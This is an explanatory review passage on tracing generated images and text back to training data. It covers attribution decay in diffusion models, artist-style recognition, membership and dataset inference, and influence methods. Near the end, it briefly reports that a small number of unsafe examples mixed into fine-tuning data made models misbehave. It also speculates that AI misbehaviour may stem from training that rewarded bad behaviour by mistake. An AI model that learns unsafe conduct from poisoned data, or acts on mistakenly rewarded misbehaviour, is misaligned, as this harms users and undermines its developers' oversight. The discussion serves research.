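In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) in effect replaced the entire training set, rather than removing one source. They trained two models on sets of face photographs with no images in common, then gave both the same starting noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the models reproduced their own training images. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble photographs in either set.

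Both sets were large samples of the same collection of celebrity faces, and the models had learned what those faces have in common. Yet if we judge dependence by removing one photograph at a time, the generated face doesn't depend on any photograph in the first set.

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) sorted face photographs along one of the main directions in which the images vary, then trained models on 3,000 photographs from the top, middle or bottom of that ordering. Given the same noise, these models produced visibly less similar faces than models trained on random sets of the same size. The generated faces depended on the kind of photographs in the training set, but hardly on which particular ones it contained.

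Wang and colleagues trace much of this to simple statistics. The simplest model that removes noise from images uses only two facts about its training data, the average image and the way pixels vary together. Its pictures already look a lot like those of a neural network trained on the same data. Consider just the average, μ. If we remove a group that makes up a share f of the training set and has its own average μ_G, simple algebra gives

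change in the average = f/(1 − f) × (μ − μ_G)

Removing an artist who made 24 of 50,000 images shifts the average by only about 0.05% of the difference between the whole collection's average and the artist's own. Removing a school of painters who made 10,000 of the images shifts it by 25% of the difference between the collection's average and the school's. But removing 10,000 images at random hardly changes the average, because a random group has about the same average as the whole collection. This fits the earlier finding that a model retrained without a random 40% of its images made strikingly similar pictures.

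The total number of images does not appear in the formula. If the collection grows and the school keeps its share, the school's effect on the average stays the same, while the effect of an artist who contributes a fixed number of works shrinks towards zero. The formula only illustrates how this can happen, because neural networks respond to much more than averages. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on different sets disagreed far more than their theory predicted.

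In Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai acknowledges that if you took out every artwork, "then obviously the model wouldn't exist." The ensembles have not tested groups between one artist and all artists, which are the groups that matter for crediting a tradition.

Dependence on groups may itself cause the decay. Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model learns are repeated across the training set, so the model can learn from other sources whatever it would have learned from a removed one. If so, deleting duplicates before training might make single sources matter more. But near-identical copies are probably only part of the cause, since Kadkhodaie and colleagues had already filtered duplicates out of their face photographs and their two models still agreed. The repetition that matters may be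 looser, such as thousands of different faces lit from the same side.

### Commercial image generators

The largest training set in these experiments had 162,770 images. Kaptur estimates that commercial models train on around a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford extend their trend line to 100 million images and get a radius of about 7, which they judge imperceptible. They compare images at 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers per image, so a distance of 7 spread evenly would change each number by about 0.016. The prediction is plausible, but it is for a training set 600 times larger than any they tested.

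Some news reports claimed much more than the evidence supports. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* calls the outputs "completely" unattributable, whereas the word in the journal article's title is "often." Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of a model that still produces something like a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed from its training data. That could happen if imitations stayed in the data, as with the *Mona Lisa* and its parodies. Dai told Yavuz much the same about David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*, but called the case speculative. A picture made from other people's images based on the painting would still depend indirectly on Hockney.

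Large training sets also contain things that appear in only one source. A user who asks for an obscure cartoonist by name may get a picture that depends heavily on a few drawings, however many other images the model was trained on. Murata and colleagues found an extreme case with their generator, which has one part per source and is built on Stable Diffusion XL, a large pretrained image generator. When they removed an invented character's only source, the character never appeared again, even when the prompt named it. This shows that extensive earlier training can't replace a source that nothing else resembles, though the result may not carry over fully to an ordinary model, because this generator keeps its sources apart by design.

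Memorized pictures are another exception. Kaptur reports, citing the journal article, that commercial models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. At that rate, a service that made ten million pictures a day would produce about ten near-copies daily. Even for a memorized picture, removing single files might not reveal the copying if the training set held duplicates.

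### Language models

MIT describes it as an open question whether attribution decay holds for large language models. If the decay comes from repetition in the data, as Dai and Gifford conjecture, it should not be limited to images. In one study, most news articles in a test set showed almost no influence from any single training document, which also suggests that the decay extends to text, although the study did not examine how influence changes with training set size.

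Wang and colleagues give a reason for caution. A diffusion model can turn starting noise into a picture without any further random choices, so two models can start from the same noise and follow similar paths. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, and each choice affects all the later ones. If removing a source changed one early word, the rest of the text could turn out differently even though the source had little effect on the model overall. A radius measured on finished texts might therefore stay large for reasons mostly unrelated to the source. Comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to a fixed text could avoid this problem, much as Murata and colleagues scored fixed pictures.

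## Can a style be traced to the artists who work in it?

Dai and Gifford removed artists from the training data and measured how the generated pictures changed. Most research on artistic style instead starts with a finished picture and tests whether a program can identify whose style it resembles. Such resemblance is closer to what artists usually mean when they say a model has copied them.

Any such test needs a definition of style. Style can be a label, such as "Cubism" or an artist's name in a caption. It can be a pattern that recurs across a body of work, even if no single picture shows all of it. Or it can be a direction in an embedding space, where works are described by numbers of the kind that similarity searches use. These definitions overlap, because researchers usually need labelled works to find the pattern or the direction.

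### Turning a style into numbers

In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or a movement. In practice, they searched the captions of 12 million web images for the names of artists, movements and media, and used those names as style tags. After removing duplicates, they had 511,921 images with 3,840 tags. They then trained a neural network to give similar lists of numbers to images that share a tag.

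The network also learned to match altered copies of the same image. Programs that recognise objects often train on copies with blurred details or shifted colours, which teaches them to ignore style. Somepalli and colleagues flipped, rotated and resized their copies instead, because those changes leave the colours and brushwork intact.

They call the resulting list of numbers a style descriptor. If f(a) and f(b) are the descriptors of two images, scaled to length 1, then

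style similarity = f(a) · f(b)

which is 1 when the two descriptors point in the same direction. Averaging the descriptors of an artist's works gives a prototype for that artist.

The researchers tested the descriptor on 80,096 works by 1,119 artists. For 65% of the test images, the most similar other work was by the same artist. The figure was 59% for CLIP, the general-purpose image network they had started from, and would be about 0.1% for guessing. The test counts every match to a different artist as an error, even if the two painted side by side and shared a style, so some of those errors may be correct matches to a tradition.

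Somepalli and colleagues then asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings in the style of 96 artists and compared the results with each artist's prototype. Georges Seurat scored high for similarity. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name is popular in prompts, scored low, although version 1.4 had imitated him well. The researchers later learned of a report that the developer had left Rutkowski's work out of the training data for 2.1.

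If so, the descriptor had detected a missing source from the outputs alone. But Verma and colleagues note that version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. The model might be able to paint like Rutkowski without connecting that style to his name. Either explanation could produce a low score, so a low score is weak evidence for the researchers' further guess that five other artists were missing too.

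### Recognising an artist from a set of pictures

One picture may show little of an artist's style, so Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, classify sets of pictures. They collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works, and trained a classifier to identify the artist of a single image. They attribute a set to an artist only if the classifier assigns at least half of its images to that artist.

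The classifier named the right artist for 72.8% of single images of real paintings it had not trained on. With voting, it recognised 89.3% of the artists. The researchers take this as strong evidence that most of these artists have a distinctive style. The others paint very much like someone else. Palma il Giovane, for example, differs only slightly from other painters of the Italian Renaissance.

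A second method gives reasons that a person can check. A program tags each image from a list of 260 terms for features such as colour, brushwork and subject, then looks for combinations of tags that few artists share. The method recognised 61.6% of the artists. One combination, "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic", belonged only to Gustave Loiseau in the collection. Many Impressionists painted landscapes, so a combination like this may be unique only because of how the program assigns tags and which artists are in the collection.

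The researchers then gave three image generators the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. On average, the voting classifier recognised 20.2% of the 372 artists, or about 75, from the generated pictures. For 16 artists, it assigned at least three quarters of the pictures to the right person. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, as well as two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

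The 20.2% figure depends on the strict voting rule and on older generators. It also depends on a classifier that was trained on real paintings and may miss a style that a generator renders slightly differently. The tag method ranked the right artist first for 13% of the artists and in the top ten for 52%, so many of the generated sets resembled both the right artist and several others.

The classifier also doesn't have to rely on style. The tags that matched generated pictures to Salomon van Ruysdael included "boats", which is a subject. A classifier trained on New Yorker cartoons could probably have assigned the Parton picture to Loper from the signature alone.

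### Which artist did the prompt name?

In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could identify the artist named in a prompt from the picture it produced. They used 1.95 million generated pictures and inserted the names of 110 artists into the same set of prompts, so that the subject of a picture would not give the artist away. Some prompts were simple ("a picture of a man in the style of…"), and others were long ones that real users had written.

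The table compares Somepalli and colleagues' style descriptor with a network that Su and colleagues trained on the pictures generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Neither model was trained on the ten new artists, but each had some reference images, either of the artists' own work or generated using their names.

| Task | Guessing | Style descriptor | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar artists, simple prompts | 1% | 66% | 75% |
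| 100 familiar artists, complex prompts | 1% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 new artists, simple prompts | 10% | 85% | 76% |
| 10 new artists, complex prompts | 10% | 44% | 58% |

The trained network seems to do as well on new artists as on familiar ones, but choosing among 10 names is much easier than choosing among 100. Tests on pictures from Midjourney, another generator, give a better idea of how much accuracy drops. The network was right 57% of the time with 34 familiar artists and 17% with 96 new ones. The style descriptor, which had learned from real art, was right 34% of the time with the first group and 43% with the second. Training the network on more prompts improved its results only for familiar artists.

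Mixed styles are harder to trace. In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named several, so about four in ten of the prompts that named any artist named more than one. Su and colleagues scored the programs from 0 to 100 on how high they ranked the right names. With simple prompts and familiar artists, the trained network scored 78 for two names and 62 for three, even though its training included mixtures. The style descriptor scored 38 and 25. For mixtures of new artists, it scored 33 and 42, slightly worse than guessing (37 and 45).

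One reason is that each added name changes the picture less than the one before. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the picture from a simple prompt and the picture with one artist's name added scored 0.57. The one-name and two-name pictures scored 0.71, and the two-name and three-name pictures scored 0.78.

These comparisons show that the artist's name in the prompt causes the change in the output, because the rest of the prompt and the starting noise stay the same. They don't show which training images taught the model to associate that name with a style. Those images could be the artist's own works, or fan art with the artist's name in the caption.

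A generator's imitation of a named artist can also differ from the artist's real style. When Su and colleagues trained their network on real artworks instead of generated pictures, its accuracy on familiar artists fell from 44% to 17%. Training on pictures from additional generators did not help with a generator missing from the training set. Two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, hardly responded to artists' names, although the researchers say these generators may still imitate a style if the user describes it.

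### What an imitation threshold counts

The difference between learning a style and learning a name also matters for the imitation threshold, the number of training images at which resemblance jumps. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, 2025), the published version of the study described earlier, estimates this threshold at 200 to 700 images.

Verma and colleagues scored styles using the descriptor from Somepalli and colleagues. They checked the scoring by asking an art expert to rate generated pictures in 20 styles, half of them below the estimated threshold. The expert's judgement of whether the model had imitated the style agreed with the threshold 95% of the time. This supports the scoring, though it is one person's opinion.

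The image counts are less reliable. The researchers counted an image only if its caption named the artist and a program confirmed the style. The model seemed to need very few images to imitate some artists. It could imitate Gustav Adolf Mossa, who had 19, but another 15,850 images were listed under just "Mossa".

Searching for other spellings can fix that problem, but it won't find imitations whose captions don't mention the artist, or similar works by other members of the same school. A model can learn the style from those images too. The threshold may therefore reflect how often a name has to appear with a style more than how many examples the style requires. Artists with many images online probably also have more imitators, which could make their own works look more important than they are.

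A model can also learn more from some images of a subject than from others. Cacee Cobb, one of the celebrities in the study, appeared in 706 images, well above the threshold for faces. But she was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her badly.

### Pictures with a known source

Unlike these tests, the one in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) starts with a known training source. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a pretrained Stable Diffusion model, each on a photograph of one object or on a few works in one style (about seven on average), then had each copy generate new pictures. The images added in fine-tuning must have influenced these pictures, so a good attribution method should rank the added images above other training images. The researchers made over 18,000 copies and 4 million pictures.

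They tested existing embeddings by hiding the added images among a million others from the web. For styles, the ten highest-ranked images included 17% to 23% of the added ones, compared with about 0.001% for random guessing. For objects, they included 19% to 55%. An embedding designed for style did worse than several general-purpose ones, even on the style test. Training the embeddings on pairs of added images and generated pictures improved the results.

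The test treats some images that influenced the output as wrong answers. One copy of the model trained on paintings by Alfred Sisley, for example, but the original model had very likely already seen many Impressionist landscapes, which also shape the new pictures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the test is still useful on average, because fine-tuning guarantees extra weight for the added images.

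That extra weight also makes the test unlike ordinary training, in which the same seven paintings would be among billions of images. The researchers also fine-tuned on larger sets of unrelated photographs. Embeddings that did well on the original test tended to do well with 10 or 100 photographs too, but the relationship was weaker with 1,000, and a tradition can easily have more works than that.

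Finding the images that influenced a picture also seems to be a different skill from recognising an artist. Somepalli and colleagues ran their artist-matching test on the embeddings that Wang and colleagues had trained. The training lowered CLIP's success rate from 52% to 26%, but barely changed that of another embedding, DINO, which went from 44% to 46%.

### A model that learned from photographs

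Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tested whether a model can learn an artist's style without first being trained on art. They trained an image generator on 9 million photographs, after using captions and image similarity to filter out art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found artwork, such as sculptures or logos, in about 70, but no paintings. The part of the model that processes prompts was trained only on text, so it may have learned about Cubism from written descriptions but not from images.

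For each of 17 artists, the researchers then trained a small set of adjustments to the model on 9 to 50 paintings, 22 on average. In a user study, 76% of participants preferred the style of the adjusted model's pictures to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was prompted with the artist's name and had been trained on an estimated 191 million images containing art. The adjusted model was chosen only 31.5% of the time against a method that makes Stable Diffusion copy the style of a reference picture. That method worked much worse with the photograph-only model, so earlier exposure to art helps some techniques.

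About two dozen works can therefore be enough to imitate an artist's style, far fewer than the imitation threshold. The results are compatible because Verma and colleagues studied images scattered through a huge training set, whereas Ren and colleagues trained on one artist at a time. Still, the smaller number means that a convincing Matisse imitation need not depend on the rest of modern painting, and that keeping an artist's work out of the main training run offers limited protection, since anyone with a few reproductions can add the style later.

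The researchers also applied the attribution method from Wang and colleagues to some of the pictures. For one in Picasso's style, the five highest-ranked training images were all paintings from the small set of examples. For one in Matisse's style and another in Roy Lichtenstein's, the highest-ranked images were ordinary photographs.

Ren and colleagues suggest that patterns in natural images may already contain the foundations of visual style. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the method found photographs of scenes similar to the one in the Matisse-style picture. The model had learned to make photographs before the adjustments, so the few added paintings must have produced the style, yet the method ranked photographs above them. These are only three examples, and the method ranks images by learned similarity without removing any from the training data. They still show that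 a ranking can reflect similar content when someone wanted to trace style.

### Scoring style and content separately

*Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed ranking training images separately for each factor of a generated picture. If the picture is a watercolour of a dog, the model may have learned about dogs from some training images and about watercolour from others, and a single score per image mixes the two.

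The method runs the model twice on the same unfinished, noisy picture, changing only one part of the prompt:

style response = activations(noisy picture, "watercolour dog") − activations(noisy picture, "photograph of a dog")

Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes the picture. Both prompts mention a dog, so most of the dog's effect on the activations should cancel out. The program repeats this at several stages of noise removal and records how strong the response is and how its direction changes. It does the same for every training image, then ranks the images by how closely their responses match the picture's, giving less weight to variation that is common across the training set.

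The researchers repeated the earlier experiment with coloured shapes, in which the training data contained no red triangles. The new method's top-ranked training image was a triangle 91% of the time when it was tracing shape, and red 91% of the time when it was tracing colour. D-TRAK, which scores the picture as a whole, almost always found the right colour but never the right shape.

The method was also tested on pictures that combined an object with one of five art styles. The top-ranked training image had the right style in 90% of cases, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. It showed the right object in only 30% of cases, compared with 0% for all the earlier methods.

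Applying this to the Parton cartoon requires choosing a comparison prompt. Comparing "New Yorker-style cartoon" with "photograph" would pick out the features that distinguish drawings from photographs, while comparing it with "newspaper cartoon" would pick out a much narrower set. The choice affects who gets credit, much as the boundary of a tradition does.

The scores also measure whether the retrieved images share the style, not whether the model needed them. Zhang and colleagues call their responses counterfactual, but they change the prompt, not the trained model. They also calculate how removing a training image would affect the comparison, but this removes the image only from the list that the program searches. They leave stronger causal tests to future work.

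### From recognition to cause

A picture can resemble an artist's work without depending on it, as in the Thomas Jones case, so recognising the artist does not establish the cause. Conversely, a model may learn from an artist how light falls on water without picking up anything that identifies the artist. Classifiers are especially likely to miss this, because they learn what distinguishes one artist from another, and a tradition consists largely of what its artists have in common. The tag method ranks matches higher when fewer artists share them. If every New Yorker cartoonist draws people at a desk in the same way, the desk does not help identify Loper, however much the model learned from the magazine's cartoons.

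Recognition can still show that a model can produce work that passes for a particular artist's, which may be what worries that artist most. It can also serve as the target function in a causal test.

For Loper, the target could be the share of generated cartoons that a classifier assigns to him. Suppose that share were 40% for the full model, 37% after retraining without his drawings, and 5% after retraining without any New Yorker cartoons. The classifier would have correctly identified Loper's style in the first model's cartoons, but the model would have learned most of that style from his colleagues' work.

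## Can a text be traced to a corpus or a community?

Writers who suspect that a language model has learned from them often start by asking whether their work was in the training data at all, a narrower question than whose style the model imitates. Suppose the members of a ghost-story forum suspect this, and the developer does not publish its data. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can still check whether it predicts the forum's stories unusually well.

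### Testing one document

A membership inference test estimates whether a document was in a model's training set. The simplest version checks for a low loss, because training lowers a model's loss on its training text. But a story full of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Other tests are designed to account for predictable text. One uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, and another compares the model's loss with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

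Researchers grade these tests by AUC, the chance that a random document from the training set scores higher than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found a flaw in some early results that had looked promising. One test had reached an AUC of about 0.7 on Wikipedia articles, but the articles from outside the training set were all newer than those inside it. With articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. When Maini and colleagues compared the newer articles with older ones that the model had not trained on either, the AUC was 0.7 again, which showed that the test had been distinguishing old articles from new ones.

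*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison using OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. It matched documents inside and outside the training set by wording and, where possible, by date and quality, and rejected outside documents that shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data. The best of 18 tests had an average AUC of 0.68, raised by collections of maths problems that were unusually easy to detect. On data from the main stage of training, such as web pages, academic papers and code, the best test overall scored only 0.59. Deliberately mismatching the two sets shifted AUCs by up to 0.42.

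*Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work on why single documents are hard to detect: training sets are huge, a model sees them only about once, and near-duplicates blur the line between documents in the training set and those outside it. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag examples that only resemble a training example. They concluded that such tests can identify a group the model has memorized, but not which members of the group it trained on. That is a serious problem for an author trying to prove that a developer used a particular story. It matters less to the forum, because a test that flags a story for resembling a training example may still show that the model trained on stories of that kind.

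### Pooling weak evidence

Even a weak test can give strong evidence about a large collection. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If we compare n training documents with n unseen ones, the expected gap between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is about

t = √n × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an AUC of 0.55, Φ⁻¹ is 0.126. With 100 documents in each group, t is 1.26, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With 1,000 documents in each group, t is almost 4, which chance would produce about once in 28,000 tries.

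Maini and colleagues built a method called dataset inference on this principle. The forum would give an arbiter its published stories and comparable writing that the developer could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter splits both collections in half and calculates 52 membership scores for each passage. It fits a linear regression on the first halves to determine how to weight the scores, since a test that works on one kind of text often fails on another. It then uses those weights to give each passage in the second halves a single score, and runs a t-test to check whether the two collections' average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

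Maini and colleagues tried this on the Pythia language models, whose training data, the Pile, has 20 parts, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. With 1,000 passages from inside the training set and 1,000 from outside, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part, and often as low as 10⁻³⁰. For more than half the parts, about 100 passages were enough. The method produced no false positives when the researchers compared two sets of unseen text. But 0.1 is a lenient cut-off, because even a valid test would falsely implicate one innocent developer in ten.

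The method needs the model's loss, which many companies do not reveal. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version that needs only the text the model generates, but it can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection. That could easily happen with a forum if a web crawler copied only some of its pages.

### The problem of finding a fair comparison

The t-test shows only that the two collections get different scores. Whether we can attribute the difference to training depends on how alike the collections were to begin with.

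In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed how hard it is to find a fair comparison even for one author. They shuffled a blogger's posts, split them into three sets and fine-tuned a language model on the first. They then ran dataset inference on the second set, which was not used in training, with the third for comparison. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly identified the second set as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

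The posts covered different topics, so the two sets differed slightly by chance. The researchers also took between 5 and 25 passages from each post. Passages from the same post tend to resemble one another, but a t-test treats them as independent, which probably made the small difference look far more significant than it was. Zhao and colleagues warn that an author could also frame a developer by supplying unusual writing for the comparison.

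Zhao and colleagues generated the comparison text. They could not use GPT-4's paraphrases, because a classifier could distinguish them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". They instead trained a generator on the author's writing to complete passages from it, which gave a closer match. To allow for the remaining differences, they trained two classifiers to tell the real text from the generated text. One used only the text, while the other also used the suspect model's membership scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores must contain information that the text alone does not, which suggests that the model was trained on the real text. Zhao and colleagues report that this method detected training data with high confidence and few false alarms, on collections ranging from one person's blog to Wikipedia.

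Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, that outsiders cannot measure how often a test would wrongly accuse a developer. Measuring this would require running the test on models trained without the disputed data, and nobody outside the company can retrain a large commercial model. The researchers recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid this problem: specially planted text, watermarks, and getting the model to reproduce the data. The forum could plant or watermark text in future stories, but not in stories that a crawler has already copied.

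Attributing outputs to a tradition is harder still, because dataset inference, like counterfactual memorization, measures only what the model learned about particular texts. It compares the forum's stories with unseen stories of the same kind, so anything the model has learned about ghost stories in general lowers its loss on both sets and cancels out. If the model had learned everything it knows about the genre from the forum, but predicted the unseen stories just as well as the forum's own, the test would find nothing.

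Finding the stories in the training data would not show that they influenced the model's ghost stories, because the model might have learned the genre mainly from published books. To find out, someone has to change the training data and see whether the model's ghost stories change.

### Training with and without a corpus

It can be hard to get permission to train a model on copyrighted writing. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) describes an unusually favorable situation in Norway. The National Library of Norway has digitized almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. Norwegian law allows research on language technology, and the rights-holders consented, so researchers could study books and newspapers controlled by publishers separately from open sources such as Wikipedia.

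As with FlexOlmo's news collection, training with and without these books and newspapers would measure only what they add to the rest of the data.

Removing whole documents can also be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the documents behind a small language model's toxic output. Removing the highest-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

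The scores had not separated toxic passages from common function words and isolated odd words in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens and penalized the model during training for learning roughly 2% of them. This cut toxicity on new prompts by a factor of four to ten, with little loss of fluency. A trait like toxicity can be spread across fragments of many documents, so removing one website or one community's posts might hardly affect it.

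Adding text to a model's training data takes less computation than removing it, because a developer can continue training an existing model. Small additions can have large effects. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations. Models fine-tuned on the mixture behaved unsafely more often than models fine-tuned on the harmless conversations alone. In the other direction, Anthropic reported in "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026) that training on stories about well-behaved AIs improved its models' behaviour.

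If stories about good conduct improve the models' behaviour, that doesn't show that the models originally misbehaved because they had learned from science fiction about villainous computers. In the one-parameter model from earlier, if 1 stands for good conduct, adding ten stories of value 1 raises the mean from 0.4 to 0.7, whether the original zeros were novels, news reports or forum arguments. In a real model, the fault might not come from writing about AI at all, since later training could have rewarded the bad behaviour by mistake.

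An experiment that adds text late in training may also miss what similar text did earlier. Matlin and colleagues point out that once a model has an ability, more of the kind of text that helped form it may add little.

A better test of the science-fiction explanation would be to train one model without stories about dangerous AI and another without an equal amount of other fiction. If the first model behaved better than the second, the stories probably contributed to the fault. If both behaved the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the data would still include film reviews, essays and forum posts that retell the same plots.

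### Working backwards from the output

Gradient methods avoid retraining. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual question and ask how training on the model's output would change its predictions of the training data. They take a text that the model has generated and make two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, adjusting the steps to limit damage to what the model already knows. They then calculate the loss of both copies on every training passage x:

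score of x = |ℓ(x, copy that finds the text more likely) − ℓ(x, copy that finds it less likely)|

For small steps, this is nearly the same calculation as an influence function. If g is the gradient of the loss on the generated text, one copy's parameters move by −ηF⁻¹g and the other's by +ηF⁻¹g, where η is the step size and F is a matrix that stands in for the Hessian. The score is then roughly

2η |∇ℓ(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g|

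The method is more practical because it needs only the losses on the training data, not a separate gradient for each passage. The researchers say it works at any level of detail, since a program can calculate the loss on a word, a paragraph or a book.

For a group of texts such as a forum's stories, though, the absolute value makes the total score depend on how we divide them up. Suppose the loss difference is 3 for one passage and −3 for another of the same length. Scored separately, the passages get 3 each, or 6 in total, but if we treat them as a single text, the differences cancel and the score is zero. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore interactions between passages and describe attribution to subgroups as an open problem.

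The researchers tested the method on two small models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one on Wikipedia summaries and the other on novels and other books from Project Gutenberg, an archive of free e-books. For each generated text, they took the highest-scoring training passages, trained the model on them for one more step and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. The table gives the average change for the book model, as a percentage of the original probability.

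| How the passages were chosen | 1 passage | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional method | 98% | 471% |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 128% | 259% |
| Shared keywords | 76% | 104% |
| At random | 43% | 43% |

On Wikipedia, keywords did best with one passage and only slightly worse than the bidirectional method with 20. The researchers take the results on books as a sign that a style comes from many passages, whereas a fact may come from one. They may be right, but the test favours gradient methods because it takes a gradient step on the selected passages, and these methods select passages by how strongly their gradients interact with the generated text. When *LoRIF* compared a similar test with the linear datamodeling score, which uses retrained models, the two agreed well for gradient methods but not for a similarity-based method.

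For four generated texts, Berdoz and colleagues also removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring passages and retrained the book model. Its loss on the texts rose more than when other methods chose the passages. This is better evidence that the passages mattered, though the check covered only four texts and removed at most 0.6% of the data.

It is less clear whether the method traces style. In the researchers' example, the prompt came from Edward P. Roe's novel *His Sombre Rivals*, and the model continued it with a rather garbled first-person battle scene. The top-ranked training passage was a battle scene from the same novel. It had the same author, narrator and subject, and much of the same vocabulary, so we can't tell which raised its score. A clearer test would use a prompt about a battle, written in the style of an author who never wrote about battles.

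### Removing the passages that score highest

*LoRIF* includes a larger test of group removal. The method is a more compact way of calculating influence scores. For each of ten test passages, the researchers used it to rank all 232,585 passages in a collection of Wikipedia text by their influence on the test passage. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked passages, retrained a small language model, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse.

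| Passages removed | Change after removing the highest-ranked | Change after removing the lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Part of each change comes from the shorter training, but the two models in each row were trained with the same number of passages removed, and they differ by more than 17 points in the last row. The ranking clearly separates helpful passages from unhelpful ones, even for a quarter of the training set.

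The members of these groups had nothing in common except their scores, and the researchers chose a new group for each test passage. A community's stories, by contrast, are fixed in advance and may have a mix of high, low and negative scores. The test shows that a group with high scores tends to matter, but not that the sum of a community's scores would match the effect of removing its stories.

### When a similar style misleads

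Jiao and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well attribution methods choose training data, find unsafe examples and trace facts. No method did best on every task. For choosing pretraining data, a simple classifier that rated how educational each page was matched or beat most of the methods that need more computation. Gradient methods looked better at tracing facts once the researchers had altered names in the training text so that a keyword search could no longer easily find the source.

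The results on unsafe examples are the most relevant to style. Jiao and colleagues scored the methods from 0 to 1 on how well they ranked unsafe training examples above safe ones. They then added safe examples that looked similar to the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score of LESS, a leading gradient method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37. A method that compared the model's internal representations of the text fell from 0.99 to 0.59. A classifier built to detect harmful content barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. They conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to similar style even when the intent is different.

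Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on what we want to trace. Someone looking for the source of dangerous advice does not want a list of refusals, but someone asking where a model learned to write in a certain tone might want one.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to trace facts to texts that support them rather than texts that are only similar. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, and trained nine existing models further on the articles and altered versions of them. Some altered versions kept the topic and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. A good method should rank these decoys below the articles that contain the answer.

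Across all nine models, including tests with disguised questions, the best standard search method put a correct source in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. A ranking program trained on similar decoys did so for 52.2%. So even for facts invented for the experiment, the better method missed the source almost half the time. The search also looked for documents that support an answer and did not test whether the model would have answered differently without training on them.

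Such decoys would be harder to write for a style. The researchers can make a decoy for a fact by deleting the sentence that contains it. But no single sentence in a ghost story contains its style, and changing enough of the story to remove the style would make it much less similar to the original.

### Which documents link a dish to a culture?

Food and clothing are easier to count than style, because they have names. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used them to study how a language model associates things with cultures. They had OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, complete openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing. Another language model then extracted 2,370 foods and 1,002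 kinds of clothing from the completions.

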